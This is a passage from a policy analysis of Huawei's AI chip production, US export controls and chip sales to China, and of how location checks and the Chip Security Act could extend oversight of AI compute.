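The 1 percent forecast may be too low because it leaves out chips with slower memory. In 2026 those chips provide three times as much computing power as chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch saw no sign in Huawei's plans that the company would keep making them, but Huawei has now divided the 960 into PR and DT versions, as it did with the 950. If the new PR version also lacks HBM, Huawei could make many more chips than Epoch's baseline allows.

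China's output also compares better with Nvidia's when measured by memory speed rather than computing power. By that measure, chips made with Chinese HBM would amount to about 3 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Memory speed may be the better measure for a company that mainly wants to run trained models, since generating answers depends so much on memory.

### A large share of a small market

Chinese suppliers will have nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

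| Supplier | Share, 2025 | Share, 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip companies | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves | 20% | 23% |
| Nvidia, AMD and other foreign companies | 34% | 21% |

These shares are compatible with Epoch's figures. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power, so all Chinese firms together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If that were 79 percent of the computing power sold in China, the whole market would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 6 percent of Nvidia's global output. The market is probably somewhat larger, because foreign chips tend to be more powerful than Chinese ones and a share counted in servers would not reflect this. But it would still be small compared with Nvidia's output unless it were several times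 larger.

Foreign companies can also lose market share without losing sales. If the Chinese market grew by 62 percent in 2026, their sales would stay the same even as their share fell from 34 to 21 percent.

Prices are better evidence of whether China has enough chips. Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Before the increase, the chip may have been fairly good value for some uses. Epoch guessed that it cost about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300. At that price, it offered less than a third of the B300's computing power per dollar but about the same memory speed per dollar. If the increase came on top of Epoch's guess, the 950DT now offers much less memory speed per dollar than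 the B300 too, but few buyers have a choice because Nvidia can't sell the B300 in China.

Of the stages set out at the start, the Ascend line has reached volume production but is far from parity. Its share of the home market shows that Chinese buyers have switched, but they might not have chosen Huawei if they could have bought any chip they wanted.

### Could bigger systems make up for weaker chips?

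Huawei accepts that its chips are weaker and tries to compensate by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and TechNode reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems based on the same chip. A larger system, with 8,192 Ascend 950s, was due at the end of 2026. Huawei has also announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s with a total speed of 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops), or almost exactly one H100-equivalent per chip.

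Charlie Chan, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, thinks such systems are narrowing "the effective gap" with Nvidia. Epoch also considers large systems Huawei's strongest area, but is less sure how well the biggest will work. In one of Nvidia's racks, all the chips can send data to each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that across thousands of chips, so neighbouring chips have fast connections and distant ones share slower links that may get congested.

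Some AI models cope well with this. Many recent ones are divided into numerous sections called "experts", only a few of which are needed for each word. Spreading the experts over many chips gives each chip less to do, and the messages between chips are tiny. Huawei has not published measurements of how its systems perform on other work.

Chan is describing a system's performance, whereas McGuire and Epoch focus mainly on the total computing power China can produce. A bigger system can get more out of weak chips, but it needs many of them, and Huawei doesn't have enough. Even under very optimistic production assumptions, McGuire calculates that Huawei could build only about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks. McGuire was arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 to China and so had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, while Huawei has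 a reason to advertise its plans. But McGuire's case uses production numbers that favored Huawei, and Huawei's own admission about supply supports it.

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of processor on top of another. Two layers fit up to twice as many transistors into the same area and shorten the distance some signals travel. Huawei used the technique in a 2026 phone chip and reports that it raised transistor density by 54 percent. The first Ascend chip with stacked layers is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031.

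Going from a phone chip to an AI chip will be hard. If 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of stacked pairs will have two working dies. With the same density of flaws, only about 1 percent of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, even if joining them caused no failures. AI chips also produce far more heat. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies in 2028, two years before Huawei does.

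The plan does show how export controls influence the direction of research. American export controls don't cover most of the machines that align and join two layers, and Epoch thinks this probably made stacking more attractive to Huawei. In China, the memory maker YMTC already joins layers this way, and Hwatsing is good at the polishing that has to come first. Besi, a leading maker of joining machines, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. Some of those machines were surely for other products, but China seems to be investing in a route that the controls left open.

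### What Chinese AI models run on

Leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train their models but use more Chinese chips to run them, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, which gives no percentages.

Training a model is harder to move to Huawei's Ascend chips than running a finished one. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, so slow connections and software faults waste a lot of computing time. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model takes fewer chips at a time, and a developer can divide the work between Huawei's two kinds of chip.

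DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Together they would have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s. In late 2025 the world's largest data centre, owned by the American company xAI, already had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, each with about the same computing power as an H100.

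Wider use could still improve Huawei's software. Nvidia's software is good partly because demanding customers have spent years finding its faults. Chinese developers now have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei, since they can't buy enough Nvidia chips and need to get the most from the chips they have. Epoch thinks this process is at an early stage and that developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

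### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, but they have been able to rent them in other countries. Market shares for China don't include these rented chips, so they understate how much Chinese developers depend on Nvidia.

A rule published on 19 November 2026 will restrict Chinese companies' access to rented American chips. An American chip in a data centre will need a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to a company based in China or with a Chinese parent, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese firm therefore won't be able to avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The requirement takes effect after 90 days, in February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote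 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing companies from using remote access to avoid the limits on physical shipments. The rule's tighter checks on foundries should also make it harder for Huawei to obtain another three million dies from TSMC.

It is too early to measure the effects, but training is likely to suffer most, since that is where Chinese developers depend most on Nvidia. By the infant-industry argument, the rule should also help Huawei by sending it more customers. But Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, and new customers won't get it more HBM in the short run, so they will mostly face higher prices or a longer wait. Over several years the extra demand could help Huawei more, because higher profits can pay for memory factories and developers forced to train on Ascends will find faults that Huawei can fix.

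The rule also affects third countries. Since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian data-centre company now risks a refusal or delay that an American competitor in Malaysia does not face, which gives it a reason to look for another supplier. Bloomberg reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. For now Huawei has few chips to sell there, because each Ascend it exports is one fewer for customers in China.

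## How long does substitution take, and can continued sales slow it?

A first working substitute has appeared anywhere from six months to more than 20 years after an export control, and few substitutes have matched the best product on the world market. Continued sales can sometimes discourage buyers from building their own, but that seems to work only while buyers expect the supply to last. The United States tried this with AI chips in 2025 and 2026, after several cut-offs, and the Chinese government responded by limiting what its own companies could import.

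The table counts years from the control to each stage. For the Chinese chip products, "not reached" means by late 2026.

| Substitute | Counted from | First working product | Volume production | World parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-bloc copies of IBM computers | About 1950 | More than 20 | 28 at most | Not reached in 44 |
| European enriched uranium | August 1974 | 3 | 9 at most | 15 at most |
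| Foreign encryption software | No clear date | Already existed | By 1998 | By 2000 |
| European "ITAR-free" satellites | March 1999 | 6, but with ITAR parts | Not reached | Not reached |
| China's DFH-4 satellite | March 1999 | Under 10 | Unclear | No evidence |
| Rare earth processing outside China | July 2010 | 3 (a new plant) | Not reached | Not reached |
| Chinese accelerator for Tianhe-2 | August 2014 | About 4 | One machine only | No evidence |
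| South Korean hydrogen fluoride | July 2019 | 0.5 at most | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 in purity, not in price |
| South Korean photoresist | July 2019 | 3.5 at most | 3.5 | No evidence |
| Chinese etching, deposition and polishing tools | May 2019 | Already existed | 6 at most | Not reached |
| Chinese EUV machines | July 2019 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Huawei AI chips made in China | August 2020 | 2 to 6 | 6 | Not reached |
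| Chinese immersion DUV machines | September 2023 | 3 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Chinese HBM | December 2024 | Under 2 | Not reached | Not reached |

### How much the starting date matters

The hydrogen fluoride figures are accurate to within a few months. Most of the others could be off by several years, usually because it is unclear when to start counting.

The time substitution takes depends on the starting date. Chinese immersion lithography took three years measured from the Dutch licences of 2023, seven from the Huawei listing, and 24 from 2002, when SMEE began work. European enrichment took three years from when the United States stopped taking new orders, but seven from the Urenco treaty. Soviet copies of IBM computers took up to 28 years from the start of CoCom, but at most 11 from the decision to copy IBM.

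Measuring substitution time from the date of the control makes a technology look easy to replace if somebody was already working on it. The table therefore omits TaihuLight, whose designers must have started well before the Intel refusal. Measuring from the start of the project gives a better idea of how hard the technology is to replace, but shows little about the control's effect.

For Huawei's chips, the date when substitution was complete is uncertain. SMIC could make the 910B by 2022, but TSMC may have made most of the 910Bs that Huawei sold. If so, the first truly Chinese-made chip in the line is the Ascend 950 of 2026.

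The efforts to build an EUV machine are also unfinished after seven years, so seven years is only a lower bound on how long it takes.

None of these intervals measures how much time a control added or saved. Only hydrogen fluoride has even a rough estimate, because Japan's share fell as far in 18 months as it would have in about ten years at the earlier pace. Averaging the intervals would mean little, since the cases are not a random sample. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA adds other cases in which controls backfired, such as machine tools and the drones that Turkey developed after the United States refused to sell it any. But Lewis dates few of the substitutes and lists mostly controls that failed.

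### Why some substitutes came faster

South Korea's two chemicals are the best comparison, because the export order, the buyers and the government were the same for both. So the size of the home market and the amount of state money can't explain why hydrogen fluoride took months to replace and photoresist took years. The clearest difference is that several countries already made hydrogen fluoride, while Japanese firms had the whole market for the restricted type of photoresist. Lithography and etching tools differ in much the same way.

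According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 1976 report for the Pentagon recommended guarding the knowledge needed to design and make a product, since a buyer could learn less from the product itself. Lewis thinks most controls fail, but he makes an exception for parts of military jet engines, where the controls concentrated on know-how.

A country's existing skill and equipment predict the first stage of substitution well, but not whether its products will match foreign ones. European firms already made satellites, Britain and France had small enrichment plants, and Huawei had a finished chip design. The Soviet Union, however, had nearly matched Western computers in the 1960s and then fell further behind.

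If other suppliers don't join a control, or break its rules, the target may get what it needs at once but take longer to develop a domestic substitute. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new, much quieter propellers. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. But a buyer who can still get good machines abroad has less reason to build its own, as Chinese chipmakers showed while ASML was still selling them DUV machines.

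State money was available in most of these cases, including the failures, so it can't explain much by itself. China's three national chip funds total about $100 billion, but lithography is still the country's weakest area. A large home market seems to help mainly once a product works. Chipmakers in China buy about a third of the world's chipmaking tools, which gave Chinese makers of etching and polishing tools plenty of customers, but the same chipmakers would not risk using a Chinese lithography machine.

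The substitutes that came closest to parity were all for products whose standard hardly changed. A reactor runs equally well on French or American fuel, and hydrogen fluoride that is almost perfectly pure can't improve much. No computer, AI chip or lithography machine in the table reached parity. Rare earths are the exception, because China still does about 90 percent of the processing although the standard for it barely changes. A stable standard therefore helps, but a rival also has to be able to make money.

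These explanations overlap, because products that only a few firms can make also tend to improve quickly. Fourteen cases are too few to tell which explanation matters more.

### Improving quickly and staying four years behind

A rival can improve quickly without catching up. If the leading company's best chip doubles in speed every two years, and a rival improves at the same rate from four years behind, the rival's best chip will always be a quarter as fast as the leader's.

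| Year | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 25 | 4 | 75 |
| 2026 | 400 | 100 | 4 | 300 |
| 2030 | 1,600 | 400 | 4 | 1,200 |

The rival's chip gets 16 times faster in eight years, but in 2030 it is only as fast as the leader's was in 2026. To catch up, the rival has to improve faster than the leader, whose chips get about 41 percent faster each year. Even at 60 percent a year, the rival would need about 11 years.

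A four-year lag matters more when the leader improves faster. A rival four years behind would have a sixteenth of the leader's performance if the leader's speed doubled every year, but half if it doubled every four years. This is partly why the performance gap between Nvidia and Huawei can grow while the lag in years stays about the same. In late 2025 McGuire calculated from the two companies' plans that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch put the lag at three to four years over roughly the same period. Huawei has since adopted a faster schedule, which has reduced the expected ratio for 2027.

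The same method converts the gap in total output into years. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, and its figures imply that Nvidia's output will slightly more than double each year until 2028. At that rate, a 26-fold gap equals about four and a half years of growth. If Nvidia's output grew by only 50 percent a year, the same gap would equal eight years.

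The lag in years is a better guide than the ratio to when a country will first be able to do something, such as train a model of a given size. The ratio better shows who can do more of it in the same year. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that the Soviet Union was still a serious military threat even though its technology trailed America's from the 1970s onwards.

### The argument for selling older chips

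Supporters of chip sales want to let China buy good American chips that are somewhat behind the best. Chinese companies would then have less reason to buy from Huawei, which would lose revenue and the chance to learn from demanding customers. Developers would also keep writing software for Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said America "must win the support of every developer", including those in China. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, has said restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Some White House officials have agreed. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), which opposes the sales, quotes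 the adviser Sriram Krishnan: "Winning the AI race = market share."

Earlier cases give some support to the argument that continued sales slow substitution. Chinese chipmakers mostly ignored local tools while they could count on American ones. Samsung and SK Hynix kept buying Japanese chemicals for years after they recognised the risk. In both cases, though, the buyers could get as much as they wanted and did not expect to be cut off soon.

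When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia made slower versions for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The United States restricted those about a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but fast memory, so it is better suited to running AI models than to training them.

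### The H20 and H200 in China

In April 2025 the Trump administration also halted sales of the H20 by requiring a licence. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August the Commerce Department approved sales of the H20 and a similar chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, on condition that the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds.

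Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. In September, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust conditions set in 2020. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter it reported that November, less than 0.1% of its revenue. Kress said that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

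On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Under a rule that followed in January, sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply available to American customers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the buyer had to screen its own customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The government charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

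Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they got:

- **Requested:** More than 3.4 million chips from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).
- **Approved by the United States:** 879,000, or about a quarter.
- **Approved by China:** Perhaps fewer than 200,000, according to a July report by The Information that Reuters cites.
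- **Delivered to the mainland:** About 10,000 each to "several" large internet companies, plus small quantities through intermediaries.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Companies could still train models with the chips they kept abroad, while Huawei faced less competition on the mainland.

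In early November, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, but had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. Kress, by then interim chief executive, gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

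The stockpile and the sales figure are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but Chinese companies have ordered a much weaker Nvidia graphics card at a list price of nearly $12,000. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales to China, or Reuters's sources overestimated the stockpile's size.

### Do imported chips take sales from Huawei?

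Opponents think the sales mainly give China more computing power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the chips were "generations beyond its domestic capabilities" (Moolenaar 2025). McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any single year until at least 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies asked for slightly more than three million.

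Even the 879,000 approved chips would have had about as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026, because an H200 has roughly the same computing power as an H100. The chips said to be in Hong Kong would have had about two-thirds as much. If "several" companies means five, the chips known to have reached them have about 6 percent as much.

Whether imports hurt Huawei depends on how short of chips China is. If Chinese companies want 3 million H100-equivalents a year and Chinese chipmakers can supply 1.1 million, imports of up to 1.9 million fill the shortage, and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Huawei loses orders only if imports exceed that amount, at which point China has nearly three times as much new computing power as it could have made alone. Small sales therefore do little to slow Huawei, and sales large enough to slow it would greatly reduce the American lead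 in computing power.

Imports could hurt Huawei sooner by lowering the prices it can charge. Huawei could hardly have raised prices by 60 percent, as it recently did, if customers could easily get H200s. Lower profits would leave it less to spend on research and memory supply, though the Chinese government could make up the difference.

The seller would also have to keep offering better chips. Huawei's Ascend 960, due in 2027, should have about as much computing power as Nvidia's H200, which will then give buyers much less reason to stay with Nvidia. Lewis describes a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States had to keep raising the speed limit for exported computers because ordinary chips improved so fast. The next step up would be Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but Congress is close to banning their sale to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell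 Chip Sales to China*).

The best argument for continuing to sell chips to China is software. Chinese developers depend on American hardware, which they used to train 100 of the 103 Chinese models that AI Frontiers counted for 2024, but those models also compete with American ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has compared AI exports to 5G, where other countries bought Huawei's equipment because the United States had no good package to offer. AI Frontiers replies that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, while a Chinese company can train or run any model it likes on an Nvidia chip. It favours renting chips to foreign customers from data centres in the United States, where American companies could check who was using them.

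### Can sales deter a government that wants self-sufficiency?

In 2014, before the United States restricted AI chips, China set out to build a leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Chinese officials could have relaxed that effort when the H20 and H200 became available, but they limited imports instead.

In December 2025, McGuire offered another explanation for China's refusal of the H20, calling it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The approval of the H200 that month fits this view, but China then restricted the H200 as well. Chinese officials may have been holding out for something better still, and the Congressional Research Service reports that they were also pressing for looser controls on HBM. Under either explanation, offering a somewhat outdated chip did not make the government less determined to replace American supplies.

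Chinese companies are much keener to buy. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of the weaker graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. If the decision were theirs, American sales would probably take a lot of business from Huawei once the shortage eased. Even so, the companies would have reason to keep a second supplier, because the United States three times cut off the best chip they could legally buy between October 2022 and April 2025. The model by Clayton and colleagues suggests that a believable promise of continued supply would help, but American policy has changed too often for anyone to rely on one.

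The Chinese government can overrule these companies, and it has apparently found a way to use American chips while still supporting Huawei. The Information reported that officials would allow limited purchases of Nvidia's H200s for training but wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models. Developers can then use Nvidia's chips for training, which Huawei's chips do worst, and Huawei keeps the customers it can serve best. This policy could still slow Huawei's progress in training, because developers who can use H200s have less reason to find and fix faults in Huawei's software.

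## What does the record predict for oversight that works through chips?

American export rules will probably still reach most of the world's new AI computing power in 2030, which should be enough to hold back the largest foreign AI projects. The rules won't catch every project that might worry regulators, because Huawei already makes enough chips for many smaller ones. Buyers outside China are unlikely to give up American chips over tracking features alone while nobody else sells comparable chips in quantity. The uranium case suggests that oversight can outlast a monopoly if new suppliers ask for similar conditions, but no such arrangement exists for chips.

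### Refusing chips and selling them with conditions

A government that controls the supply of chips can block sales to certain buyers, as the United States does when it keeps Nvidia's best chips from Chinese companies. Or it can allow sales on conditions, as the United States did with reactor fuel.

Refusing to supply chips works only if every capable supplier takes part, including the makers of chipmaking tools and memory, and if the buyer can't make its own chips. Even a poor substitute weakens the refusal, because a company with no other choice will buy a chip half as good as Nvidia's.

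Oversight conditions work as long as buyers prefer an American chip with conditions to any chip without them. Although a poor substitute does little harm, a good one can do a lot even with a small share of the market, because it gives every dissatisfied customer an alternative. American suppliers also all have to impose the same conditions, or buyers will choose the least demanding supplier.

| Condition | How it works | What it needs from buyers | Position in early December 2026 |
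|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | The chip or its owner regularly proves where it is | Acceptance of foreign tracking or inspection | Congress is close to requiring them for exported AI chips |
| Usage reports | A data centre reports who uses its chips, and perhaps for what | Cloud companies willing to name their customers | Partly in place, through a new US rule and Nvidia's own terms |
| Licences that expire | The chip slows down or stops unless someone renews a digital permit | Trust that a foreign government won't switch off their data centres | A proposal, which Nvidia opposes |

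If a customer ignores a location check or files a false report, the seller's main sanction is to refuse the next order. That threat was stronger for reactors, which regularly need new fuel, than for chips, which can run for years without their maker's help. Location checks and usage reports therefore give the seller lasting influence only over buyers who want the next generation of chips, and only if that generation is clearly better than the alternatives. An expiring licence would bind even a customer who never planned to buy again, but it would also give that customer the strongest reason to buy elsewhere in the first place.

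### How a chip can prove where it is

CSET's September 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips* favours "ping-based" checks backed by physical inspections. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply comes back within that time, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its position.

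CSET puts the accuracy of chip location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A location check also can't show who is using the chip, so it does nothing about a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia.

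CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objects that a state could fool the location checks with proxies or artificial delays. But a delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so this objection applies better to checks based on internet addresses. A more serious danger is that someone might extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer from a permitted country. CSIS more convincingly points out that some data centres stay off the internet for security, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A missing reply will therefore often have an innocent explanation, and someone will have to check in person.

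The equipment would be cheap for Nvidia, whose revenue was more than $50 billion a quarter in 2025. CSIS estimates that the company would need a software update costing less than $1 million and 100 to 500 trusted servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Staff and inspections would cost extra, and CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill to require tracking, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia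 put nothing in writing. However, developers had already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026), and Nvidia announced a location requirement for some customers within weeks of Foster's remarks.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have some way of showing that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden country. In July 2026 Senate negotiators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

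On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for the chip measures proposed for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The measures are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

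The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is weaker than the original. The passages below come from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training that quotes the bill at length.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 House version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
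| Government study of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them | Mandatory, within two years of the study | Optional, within two years of the study |

If the bill becomes law this month on those terms, the deadline for basic checks would be December 2027, and for stronger ones about the end of 2030. The Commerce Department could act sooner.

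The Commerce Department could also accept periodic inspections of the buyer's site as the basic mechanism, instead of ping-based checks. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler with notice could bring missing chips back or hide chips that shouldn't be there. The bill would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

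Usage reports and limits are further from adoption. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* says the original bill's study was to cover "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing. According to CSIS, the study was also to consider ways of slowing chips down. But the draft that CSIS examined did not require kill switches, and it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Licences that expire would be hard to fit within those terms.

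The other two bills rely on denying exports. The AI Overwatch Act contains the proposed ban on Blackwell sales to China and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking tools. Negotiators have softened its servicing rules, so ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. Separately, the Senate voted unanimously in May for a programme to encourage whistleblowers to report chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026).

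### Conditions that buyers already face

The US government has imposed some conditions without a new law. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, under the Commerce Department's November rule, an overseas data centre needs a licence if it supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. The points combine a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

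On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no starting date. This free tool lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for American audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 1 percent of those Epoch estimates Nvidia made in 2025 and 2026. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Blackwell and newer chips, which leaves out the H100s and H200s already in use.

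Neoclouds must also hand over customer lists before Nvidia allocates them chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

Nvidia can make these demands because customers want more chips than it can supply. Once supply catches up, it will have to compete for orders and will be less willing to ask customers awkward questions. Conditions that depend on Nvidia choosing to impose them may therefore not last, even if it keeps its technical lead.

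### Why covering 96 percent can still miss a dangerous project

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 0.88 million. The United States can regulate Nvidia, so oversight could cover at most about 96 percent of the two firms' output. The Chip Security Act would apply only to exported chips and would do little about the millions already in data centres or those smuggled to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that such smuggling takes place.

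Now suppose that one project in China gets 1 percent of Huawei's output, or 8,800 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a kind of arithmetic common in AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the project uses 40 percent of that speed. It trains a model for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

8,800 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

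The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and it puts extra duties on the developers of such models. This project would perform nearly three times that many operations with less than 0.04 percent of the two firms' combined output.

The 40 percent figure may be too high for Huawei's chips, because DeepSeek could not complete a training run on them. The table shows how much of Huawei's 2026 output a 90-day run would need at lower rates of use and with higher thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

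| Size of training run | At 40% use | At 20% use | At 10% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 3.7% | 7.3% | 15% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 37% | 73% | 146% |

Even if 90 percent of the chips' capacity went unused, a training run at the European threshold would take a tiny part of Huawei's production. A developer with fewer chips could also train for longer, and a run lasting a full year would need only a quarter as many. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers would therefore halve every percentage in the table if it worked equally well.

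The share of chips under oversight is a poor guide to how many projects escape it, because a project needs a certain amount of computing power, whatever share of the world's total that is. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. Even if they inspected nearly all the world's reactor fuel, one plant outside the system could make enough material for a bomb, as one in India did.

The share can rise even as more projects escape. The next table applies the same arithmetic to Epoch's forecasts, assuming 40 percent use and 90-day runs. For 2030, it holds Nvidia's output at the 2028 level, so the true share would probably be higher.

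| Year and assumption | Huawei's output, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia's output | Share within American reach | Runs of 10<sup>26</sup> that Huawei's output could support at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million | 96% | 27 |
| 2028, with only Chinese HBM | About 1 million | Almost 100 million | 99% | About 30 |
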